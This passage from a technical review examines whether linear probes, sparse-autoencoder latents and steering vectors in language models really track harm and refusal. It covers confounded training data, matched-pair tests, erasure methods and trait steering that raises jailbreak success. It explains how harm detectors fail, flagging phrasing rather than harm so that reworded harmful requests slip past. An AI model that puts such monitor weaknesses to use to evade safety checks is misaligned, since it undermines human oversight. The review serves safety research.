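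Another experiment bears more directly on the mismatch. Instead of fixing the latent's value, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the value the encoder computed before the cut-off. Multiplying it by 100 slightly raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts and did not change the benchmark scores. They suggest that the latent responds weakly to alarming words in those prompts, which would make it partly a proxy for vocabulary, but they did not check which words it responded to. They found the latent in the text of a refusal, so it may represent refusal accurately, in which case there was no reason to expect it to track harm.

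### Choosing better latents

Poor results with one latent may come from choosing the wrong latent. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) measures how well different methods can make a model include a given concept in its answers, and it found that simple baselines beat SAEs. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

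Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of this result. *AxBench* relied on existing labels for its latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to concepts again, using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then checked how well a threshold on that share predicted the tag. They also filtered for latents with a strong influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better.

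So the earlier result reflected bad labels as well as bad directions. But the new result covers only the best 50 pairs of latents and tags, so it shows that good latents exist for some topics. Harm may not be one of them, since single latents detected it badly in Google DeepMind's experiments. The method also needs labelled data again and inherits any confounds in the tags.

A newer experiment on steering refusal found the same trade-off as in Phi-3 Mini. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) published SAEs for Qwen3 chat models and searched for a refusal latent using a single refused request about hacking. Adding the latent's direction to the 4-billion-parameter model raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 69% to 95%, and of safe ones from 3% to 52%. The gap in refusal rates between unsafe and safe prompts narrowed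 on all three test sets. In a model less than half that size, where steering had a smaller effect, the gap widened on two of the three. The experiment aimed to make the models refuse everything, so over-refusal doesn't count as a failure.

Steering the larger model with a random latent, as a control, reduced its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 69% to 2%. This doesn't show that the model had started to help, because the test counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish therefore counts as an answer, and the steering was probably strong enough to produce it.

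### Suppressing harm as well as adding refusal

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that strengthening refusal isn't enough while the latents that support a harmful answer remain active. Their method handles refusal and these latents separately.

1. It lets the unsteered model begin its answer. It then estimates how much each latent contributed to that opening, by multiplying the latent's value by the gradient, and sets the largest contributors to zero for the whole reply.
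2. It adds a fixed set of refusal latents at the start of the reply. These are latents that are more active in refusals than in ordinary answers and in harmful ones.

The first step selects whichever latents support this particular answer, so it doesn't need a latent that stands for harm. The selection can include narrow latents that may have absorbed part of a broader concept. For a request about laundering money through a film's crowdfunding campaign, it included latents for buying drugs and looking up private addresses. These have little to do with film or fundraising, and Ding and colleagues interpret them as signs of more general support for harmful content.

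They tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without chat training that rarely refuses anything, using 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks. They had revised the requests until the model answered most of them, which is why the rate in the first row is high. The second row shows their adaptation of O'Brien and colleagues' method. "Collapsed" means the output was degenerate. A few remaining replies were safe but were not refusals.

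| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals | Collapsed | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Refusal latents only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% |

With the older method, harmful answers fell by 25 points, but refusals fell too. About three quarters of the apparent improvement came from broken output, just as nonsense had improved the toxicity scores. Ding and colleagues also tested each half of their own method separately. Suppression alone mostly produced safe replies that weren't refusals, while adding refusal latents alone left many harmful answers.

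Without the gate, REINS made the model refuse more safe prompts and changed its output on unrelated ones. This follows from the first step, because the latents that support the answer to a harmless request are the ones that make that answer useful, and the method still sets them to zero.

The gate applies REINS only to prompts that look harmful, and it removed nearly all of these side effects. To build it, Ding and colleagues average each prompt's latents over its tokens, subtract the average for harmless and general prompts from the average for harmful ones, and keep the largest differences. The gate opens for a new prompt if its cosine similarity with the result is high enough. This method is another difference of means, computed on latents instead of raw activations, and it can pick up the same confounds. In their example pair, the harmful prompt tells a first-person story about managing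 a film campaign and asks for a detailed guide, while the safe one is a single plain question about marketing. If the calibration prompts also differ in this way, the gate may partly detect the storytelling. A harmless request told as the same kind of story would be a harder test.

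## Testing whether a direction follows harm or only its usual signs

A probe can classify nearly every held-out prompt correctly without detecting harm, because held-out prompts usually come from the same datasets as the training prompts and share their accidental features. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on prompts that lacked some of those features to find out what the probes respond to.

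Classifiers were trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier used the activation at the last token of the prompt, in the model's last layer. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections they were trained on. On Dolly, an unseen collection of harmless prompts, their accuracy was 79 to 95%. But they flagged at most 43% of the harmful prompts in two other unseen collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. The Gemma-3-27b classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions missed every HarmBench prompt.

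Random guessing would have flagged about half of the unseen harmful prompts. A rate near zero means these prompts resembled the harmless training prompts in whatever way the classifier had learned to use. It may have relied on phrasing. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so a classifier that had learned to flag questions would fail in this way. Testing on unseen collections can't confirm this explanation, because they also differ from the training data in topic, length and vocabulary.

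### Removing the harm but keeping the form

To isolate the form of a prompt, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and keep the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts to remove the original sentence structure. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

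| Model | Original AdvBench prompts | Harm removed, same structure | Harm removed and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Every prompt in the last two columns is harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means the classifier raised a false alarm on 75.6% of them. Rephrasing stopped most of the false alarms, so the form of an AdvBench prompt was evidently enough to trigger most of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers depend heavily on phrasing.

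In the running example with commands and questions, a harmful command scores 1.7 along the estimated direction, a harmless command 0.9 and a harmless question 0. A detector with a threshold of 0.85 flags both commands and clears the question, as in the table. A direction that tracked only phrasing would give the same three results, so this comparison cannot distinguish it from one that also follows harm.

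A researcher can distinguish the two directions by scoring harmful questions, which score 0.8 along the estimated direction but would score 0 along a pure phrasing direction. With all four scores, a researcher can also separate the effect of harm from the effect of phrasing. Harm raises the score by 0.8 among both commands (1.7 − 0.9) and questions (0.8 − 0), while command phrasing raises it by 0.9 whether or not the prompt is harmful. Wang and colleagues did not include harmful prompts rephrased in the same way, so their results can't show how much of the score comes from harm.

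The rewriting may also have introduced new signs. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacements that look or sound like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the harmless prompts were probably odd English. Rephrasing would have made them fluent again, but it would also have given them the style of a language model. A language model also wrote most of Alpaca's harmless instructions, so part of the recovery in the last column could come from that resemblance.

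### Word counts and an untrained network

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short word sequences occur in each group. On held-out prompts from the familiar collections, these classifiers were 84 to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Since word frequencies alone predict the labels this well, a probe's high accuracy on these datasets is no evidence that it detects anything more. But the probe doesn't necessarily use the words, because two classifiers can agree on easy data for different reasons.

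An untrained network is a stricter baseline. In an exploratory report posted on an online forum, researchers tracked harm directions through the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, from random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each of seven kinds of harm, they computed a difference of means at 39 checkpoints. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1.

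Separation was already about 0.9 near the start of training. A network with random weights has no concept of harm, but different words still produce different activations, and a difference of means can detect those differences. When the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts, separation at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum, so some other accidental sign must have remained after the rewording.

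They then used Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts. When the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, separation began near chance and rose during training, as expected for a concept the model learns. When the harmless prompts had been rephrased, separation was again high early in training. This supports the suspicion that rephrasing itself adds a sign that distinguishes the prompts, since random weights can't separate them by meaning.

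This result comes from one model and one layer, in a report presented as a starting point, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The control is easy to run and interpret, because a direction's performance on random weights can't come from a learned concept.

### Matched pairs and thresholds

Wang and colleagues' classifiers also flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, so alarming words alone can trigger them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, and they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

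A low false-alarm rate on XSTest isn't enough to show that a direction follows harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) computed a difference of means from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of five models, then set the threshold to catch 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts. Schwarz tested these detectors on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation and a request to adapt it for an attack use much of the same vocabulary.

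| Model | Harmful requests flagged (of 70) | Harmless twins flagged (of 70) | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The detectors look almost perfect on XSTest but flag most of the legitimate work in the pairs. Classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts using only word or character frequencies also flagged at most 5% of the XSTest prompts, although they ranked the pairs barely better than chance. So a detector that relies entirely on vocabulary can pass XSTest if the alarming words it learned aren't the kind that XSTest uses.

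The detectors still captured some information about harm, since the harmful request scored higher than its twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But a single threshold does not separate harmful from harmless requests well, because the topic shifts both scores in a pair. If a pair about malware scores 9 and 8 and a pair about phishing scores 6 and 5, any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about malware. AUROC, which compares every harmful request with every harmless one, fell from at least 0.996 on the easier data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. Thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others still had error rates of 23 to 33%, averaged over harmful and harmless requests.

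After a test rules out one usual sign of harm, a probe may still rely on others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), probes separated harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly when both had the same number of words, so they did not depend on length. But their AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.93 on requests from new sources, where the harmless ones were written to look harmful.

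### Whether the model or the training data is at fault

These failures could mean that the models represent harm poorly, or that the probes learned the wrong thing from narrow data. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they report these results only for the original datasets, where word counts also do very well. Asking the models about the harmless prompts with harmful structure would have been a better test.

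Wang and colleagues also tried other layers and classifiers, found the same failures, and concluded that superficial learning is inherent to probing. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because every training prompt with the form of an AdvBench prompt was harmful, so a classifier that labelled all prompts of that form as harmful made no training errors on them. Kumar and colleagues proved that trained probes can rely on irrelevant features even when they don't need them, but different training data can change which features help.

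Schwarz reports that probes trained on some of the matched pairs and tested on others reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. Probes trained on all 70 pairs reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two further collections of pairs. The activations therefore contain information that separates the pairs, but the original detectors had not learned to use it.

That information may still come largely from the wording. The word-frequency classifier reached 0.955 when it was also trained on pairs, and adding activations to text-based predictions did not measurably improve them. Legitimate requests may share words such as "review" or "authorised". The two requests in a matched pair have the same topic, so the topic can't indicate harm, but the words that state the purpose still can. A malicious user can type the words found in legitimate requests too.

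Schwarz also computed a difference of means from about 3,000 varied requests, without training on the pairs, and adjusted it for how much the activations vary in each direction. It reached 0.945 to 0.974 on the same 70 pairs. The broader data, the adjustment or both must have helped, but the experiment changed them together, so it doesn't show which.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, designed their data to remove such signs from the start. They built six datasets of up to a million examples, in pairs that share every word except those that decide the label. One pair has a request about printing passable banknotes and a matching request about stage money. Since the deciding words could also become a sign, Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing under one label and used them under the other in later pairs.

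Even on such data, probes improved steadily with more labels and larger models. Wu and Wei define error as 1 − AUROC. For one type of probe that judges whether statements are true, in Qwen2.5 models, the error typically lies within about 0.03 of

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

where D is the number of labels, N is the number of parameters in billions and the floor is 0.15 · N^(−0.22). For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.45 with 200 labels, which is close to chance, and 0.14 with 10,000. The model is the same in both cases. The constants differ between tasks and model families, but a probe that fails after a few hundred examples clearly doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

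More labeled examples don't help if they all contain the same accidental sign of harm. Wang and colleagues' classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar prompts in a model with 72 billion parameters, so their training data had enough examples of that kind. The data lacked harmless prompts that look like harmful ones.

### What successful steering proves

Steering is a stronger test in one respect, because it shows that a direction affects what the model does. But as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, many other vectors would have the same effect. Adding a small push αv to an activation changes the model's scores for the next token by approximately

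αJv

where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output score with respect to every number in the activation. If some vector z satisfies Jz = 0, then J(v + z) = Jv, and v + z has the same effect as v. The vectors with this property make up the null space of J.

If an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two, the vectors (1, 2, 9) and (1, 2, −9) have identical effects on the output, although their cosine is −0.88. Testing more prompts doesn't help tell them apart as long as the third number never affects the output.

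Venkatesh and Kurapath found the same equivalence between two directions they computed for each trait, the difference of means and the first principal component. Where the two had a cosine of −0.54, the trait scores of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which is negligible by convention.

There is more reason to doubt that either vector did much. Their cosine is −0.54, so adding one partly subtracts the other, and similar effects would be surprising. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a version of the study with three traits, reports that random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector achieved 96 to 101% of its trait score. A random vector is unlikely to make a text as formal or polite as a vector computed for that purpose. More likely, neither changed the text measurably, since the ratio of their scores would also be close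 to 100% if steering did nothing.

The formality scores also seem to have been near the top of their scale, which would leave little room for an increase. Venkatesh and Kurapath had expected the scores to correlate strongly across prompts if the vectors were equivalent, but the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41 in the larger of two runs.

The random vectors were not in the null space either. Adding one changed the output scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare this to turbulence, a large change that doesn't push the text consistently towards any trait. That is plausible, but it means only that their measure of the trait missed the change. They estimated that the null space makes up at least 86% of the dimensions, but they based this on how activations vary, not on what later layers ignore. The mathematical argument still holds for small pushes,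 but we can't tell from the experiments how serious the problem is in practice.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that adding a refusal vector made three models decline at least 97% of harmless instructions. For two of the models, the researchers also computed the vector in two other ways. The three vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same internal connections, and the connections identified with one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. The dimensions that mattered most for each vector also overlapped far more than chance would predict.

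This fits the idea that much of a steering vector is irrelevant, but suggests that the effective part is not arbitrary. The overlap in dimensions is weaker evidence than the shared connections. Cheng and colleagues selected dimensions by how strongly the output responds to each one, which depends mainly on the model, so we would expect vectors with the same effect to share some of them. All three methods also used the same harmful and harmless prompts, so they could agree because they picked up the same confound rather than the same cause of refusal. The study covers only refusal, at one layer per model.

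### A vector that only changes the label

Steering can also produce a perfect benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos tested their vectors for judging contradictions on models including a small Llama model that always answered "entailment", meaning that one statement follows from another. It therefore judged every valid conclusion correctly but got every contradiction wrong. For example, it answered that Alice being married to Bob entails that Alice is married to Alice.

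When Yuan and Vlachos applied a steering vector only to the contradictions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. They then applied it to questions that the model already answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model labelled 298 of 500 valid conclusions "contradiction". If the vector had improved the model's reasoning, these answers should not have changed.

Two other controls point to the same explanation. Just raising the score of the word "contradiction" reproduced the results on the original benchmark. Adding the vector only at the final answer, when it could change the model's choice of word but not its reasoning, produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the written reasoning had no effect.

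However, the published table of steering strengths doesn't fit the text's claim that no strength corrects the contradictions without damaging the other answers. The table shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, even when the vector is applied to every question. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the audit. If the table is right, the damage comes from steering too strongly at least as much as from a faulty direction. The test with the final answer doesn't depend on whether the table or the text is right, though it also used a strength of 1.5.

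The experiment concerns logic, but a refusal vector could similarly make the words of a refusal more likely without changing the model's judgement of the request, as results from the reply inversion task suggested for one refusal direction. Yuan and Vlachos warn that a model corrected in this way would remain vulnerable when the prompts change. An equivalent audit for harm would apply the vector to tasks the model already gets right, including some where the correct response to a harmful request is not a refusal.

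### A test protocol

No single one of these tests is enough, but together they rule out most of the alternatives to harm:

1. **Baselines.** Train a word-frequency classifier on the same examples, and compute the same direction in a network with random weights. If either does about as well as the direction, the dataset can't show that the direction tracks harm.
2. **Four kinds of prompt.** For each suspected sign, such as command phrasing, collect harmful and harmless prompts with and without it. If a language model rewrites any of them, it should rewrite all four kinds. Report how far the score moves with harm and how far it moves with the sign.
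3. **Unseen sources.** Test on harmful and harmless collections that played no part in training, and include pairs on the same topic. Keep the original threshold, and report AUROC as well, to show whether the ranking or only the threshold has failed.
4. **Interventions.** Steer or project on requests that the model already handles correctly, both harmful and harmless. Compare the result with a random direction that disturbs neutral text equally, and with a plain increase in the probability of refusal words. First confirm that the intervention changes the behaviour by more than the random direction does.
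5. **Joint reporting.** At every setting, give the number of harmful requests missed and the number of harmless ones lost. For an intervention, also count broken outputs separately and measure accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Either number in the last step can be misleading without the other. On Schwarz's matched pairs, the differences of means caught 94 to 100% of harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless twins. Other classifiers trained on the same prompts flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful requests. The size of the test also matters, because a detector that flags none of 250 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 15,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

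## Correcting the direction and limiting side effects

How to repair a faulty intervention depends on what went wrong. If the examples used to estimate the direction contain a confound, the developer needs better examples or a way to filter the confound out. If the direction is correct but overlaps with useful ones, the developer has to change the edit. Some methods keep the same direction and edit but apply the edit to fewer inputs.

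### Filtering out a confound

Matched prompts are the simplest remedy, but they cancel only the confounds their writer thought of. Xenos and colleagues, who planted a topic in their training data, designed contrastive covariance steering to remove unlabelled confounds. They assume that properties such as topic or length vary among the examples of every concept, while properties specific to the target concept vary mainly among the target's own examples.

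The method needs examples of several concepts and has five steps:

1. Compute the average activation for each concept, and then the average of these averages, called the grand mean. The target's displacement δ is its own average minus the grand mean.
2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its examples lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. Form the matrix A = S(target) − r · (average S of the other concepts), where r is a weight.
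4. Find the k leading eigenvectors of A. These are the directions along which the target's examples scatter most, compared with the examples of the other concepts.
5. Project δ onto these directions and steer along the result.

In the test with the planted topic, filtering cut the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. Skewing the topics then lowered the steering score by 12%, to 0.543, compared with 46% without filtering. The method also beat six other ways of steering in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover topics, personality, emotions and truthfulness, but not harm.

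The method can fail completely when harm data has only two classes, as it often does. The grand mean then lies halfway between the two class averages, so both groups are displaced from it equally. With r = 1, these displacements cancel in A, leaving only the difference in spread within the groups. In the running example, 90% of the harmful prompts and 40% of the harmless ones are commands, so the variance of phrasing is 0.20 in the harmful group and 0.54 in the harmless group. A therefore has the value −0.34 for phrasing and 0 for harm, and its leading direction is exactly harm.

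If instead 60% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones are commands, the difference of means is the same as before, but phrasing now varies more among the harmful prompts. A's value for phrasing is +0.34, so a filter that keeps one direction keeps phrasing and discards harm. The planted-topic test was probably a favourable case, since a set with 90% of its examples from one topic varies little in topic. Adding more classes of harmless text would help only if their phrasing varied too.

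### Splitting a vector into parts

Hiramatsu and colleagues keep the contaminated vector and try to identify its components. They record activations at every token of unsafe and safe replies. From each unsafe-reply activation, they subtract the most similar safe-reply activation in the same batch. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences and treat its decoder directions as candidate components of the steering vector.

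To label a part of a vector, Hiramatsu and colleagues steer the model along that part and ask a language model how the answers changed. They discard parts that are unrelated to the dataset, don't have the effect their label describes, or duplicate another part. Unlike the usual label for an SAE latent, this label describes the effect of steering, which is what a developer needs to know. When they removed the refusal-related parts of their "unsafe" vector, the model's behaviour changed as expected from the labels.

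Someone still has to decide which of the parts the method finds belong to harm. It is easy to see that refusal doesn't belong in an "unsafe" vector. Slang or graphic detail is harder to judge, because it could be an accident of the dataset or part of what makes a reply harmful. The small autoencoder may also split or absorb concepts, as larger ones do.

### Edits that disturb other features least

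When the direction d is correct but overlaps with useful directions, Nguyen and colleagues choose the edit that does the least collateral damage by their measure. They search among all activations that have the original length and a required cosine with d. Nobody can list all the features that matter, so they estimate the matrix Σ in the measure from the model's activations on ordinary text. A change counts as more damaging if it lies along a direction in which ordinary activations are large. An algorithm moves the activation step by step across the sphere of permitted activations until the damage stops falling. If changes in all directions count as equally damaging, the result is a plain rotation towards d.

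With the method Nguyen and colleagues tested, models kept up to 20% more accuracy on general benchmarks than with plain addition at equal steering success. The test was on weakening refusals, so it shows only that the method preserves general accuracy better, not that it makes a model safer.

A gentler edit along a wrong direction is still wrong. Without the condition on length, the cheapest change that raises the reading along d by one unit is

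Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹d)

In the running example, plain addition moves an activation 0.8 units along harm and 0.6 along phrasing. If changes along phrasing are penalized four times as heavily as changes along harm, the lowest-penalty edit moves it 1.10 along harm and 0.21 along phrasing, which happens to correct most of the error. If changes along harm are penalized four times as heavily instead, the edit moves it 0.38 along harm and 1.15 along phrasing, so it mostly changes phrasing. Both edits reach the required reading, but that reading is taken along the proxy direction rather than along harm itself.

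Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, limit damage in another way. They assume that natural inputs produce activations near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the whole space. An edit that stays on this surface should preserve other concepts better than an equally effective edit that leaves it. Their method repeats three steps for each activation:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and compute how the activation would have to change to alter the probe's prediction.
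2. Find the nearest unedited activations, determine the main directions in which they spread, and keep only the part of the change that lies along those directions.
3. Remove the activation's component along the result, but move it no further than a set fraction of the distance to its neighbours.

The method retrains the probe every eight rounds and can also run after an older eraser such as INLP or LEACE. Across 119 settings, covering 13 language models and a set of face photographs, this consistently left less of the concept for new probes to recover.

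The surface comes from natural data, which may contain the same associations as the labels. If harmful requests mostly concern chemistry and harmless ones cooking, moving an activation along the surface from harmful to harmless may also move it from chemistry to cooking. The constraint keeps the edited activation realistic, but the edit can still remove the subject of the question.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

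Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise in many steps, and cross-attention layers bring the text prompt into each step. To estimate a direction for a concept, a developer compares the activations of these layers on paired prompts with and without the concept. Directions for similar concepts overlap, so steering against the video-game character Sonic, for instance, can turn the cartoon dog Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

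*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a developer's list of concepts to keep and computes a direction for each. The retain subspace is the span of these directions. Let o be the share of the erasure direction's squared length that lies in this subspace. RASteer removes a fraction 1 − o of the part of the erasure direction that lies in the subspace, then rescales the result to length 1. It then subtracts from each activation a multiple of that activation's component along the corrected direction.

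Removing the whole shared part would protect the retained concepts best, but erasing the target requires some of it too. When Wu and colleagues removed all of it to erase Snoopy, Snoopy remained recognisable. If o is 0.25, full removal leaves a direction with a cosine of 0.87 to the original, while RASteer's has a cosine of 0.93. If o is 0.9, meaning the target and a retained concept are nearly alike, full removal leaves a cosine of only 0.32. RASteer hardly changes the direction in that case, so it prioritises erasing the target and hardly protects the retained concepts.

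On a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, RASteer cut unsafe detections from 612 to 13, as counted by NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. An earlier method that uses the unfiltered direction left 24. Of the 612 original detections, 326 were feet, bellies and armpits, so a picture of someone on a beach could add several to the total. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 182 to 3, so the method clearly works on nudity, but detections of male genitalia fell only from 7 to 5. NudeNet doesn't detect whether a picture is violent or degrading.

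On everyday captions, pictures matched their captions as well as before. The list of concepts to keep contained only "person", "dog", "car", "pizza", "train" and "bench", so some of the protection extends beyond the list. But everyday captions rarely describe anything close to nudity, so medical illustrations, swimmers and classical statues would have been a harder test. In the experiments with cartoon characters and painters, Wu and colleagues measured preservation only on concepts on the list.

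Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing a concept from an image generator affects related concepts in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. For example, they erased "cat" and asked for tigers, or erased Van Gogh and asked for Cézanne. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested object or artist in the pictures. The five methods alter the generator's weights or its text encoder, so they are not steering methods, but steering also has to remove a concept without damaging related ones.

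| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

UCE preserves neighbouring concepts best, but it leaves the erased object recognisable in two out of five images. Receler erases most thoroughly, but accuracy on similar artists falls by two thirds. Some of the confusion between artists may come from the classifier, which recognised similar artists only 69% of the time before any erasure.

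### Harmless traits that change refusal

Steering towards a harmless trait can also affect a model's safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then sent them harmful requests, with and without simple attacks. Depending on the trait, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Steering also changed how often the models refused benign prompts. In the Qwen models, steering towards self-awareness made these refusals rarer, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them much more common.

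Each trait's vector came from multiple-choice questions in which the two versions of a prompt differed only in the letter of the answer, which leaves little room for a confound in phrasing or topic. The traits more likely affected the attacks because their vectors overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the traits affected one of the attacks.

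Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from the trait's vector before steering, but this shrank the average shift in attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. So although the cosine predicts the damage well, most of the damage doesn't pass through the component it measures. Refusal may depend on several directions, and a vector that opposes one of them probably opposes others. Later layers may also recreate the refusal component from what remains of the vector.

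Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore search for the harmful component instead of assuming that they know it. From the steering vector v they project out a direction r, and they train r with three goals:

- On harmful prompts, the steered model should give refusal words at least the probability that the unsteered model gives them.
- On prompts about the trait, its output should stay within a set distance of the output with the original vector.
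- On benign prompts, refusal words should not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

Training optimises the first goal and treats the other two as limits. It raises the weight on a limit when the vector exceeds it, and lowers the weight once the vector is back within the limit. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests over three traits and seven settings, six of which are attacks.

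| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the known direction barely reduced attack success, while removing the learned one brought it below the level without steering. The correction also worked against three attacks that Li and Kasneci had left out of training. The traits mostly remained, though the positive effect in Qwen2.5-14B fell to about 75% of its original size.

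Li and Kasneci also trained the direction without one or both limits, using Llama-3.1-8B and a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. All figures are changes from the unsteered model. Changes in attacks and false refusals are in percentage points, and changes in corrigibility are on a ten-point scale.

| Version | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
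| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Full method | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on changes to the trait | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Another table in the paper gives −5.6 for false refusals with the original vector, apparently in the same setting, so one of these entries may be an error. With neither limit, attack success fell only about two points more than with the full method, but the model refused half of the benign prompts it used to answer, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen the worst version.

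Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful component of a steering vector can be separated from the useful one. The correction works, but this explanation is doubtful. A component along a single refusal direction should make refusals more likely when the vector is added and less likely when it is subtracted. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, both adding and subtracting the corrected vector lowered the success of most attacks below the unsteered level. The vector may simply disrupt those attacks, many of which depend on exact wording. Projecting out an estimated refusal direction that is not exactly aligned with the true one can also add a refusal component to a vector that had none.

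### Is faithful removal possible?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claim that the difficulty is fundamental. They call an intervention faithful if it removes every trace of the harmful concept and leaves the rest intact. For linear settings, they rely on the theorem behind LEACE. For nonlinear settings, they state an impossibility theorem. If activations carry any information about the label, replacing them all with their average distorts them less than any other edit that makes them fully independent of the label. Removing the concept completely with the least distortion would therefore erase everything else the activations encode.

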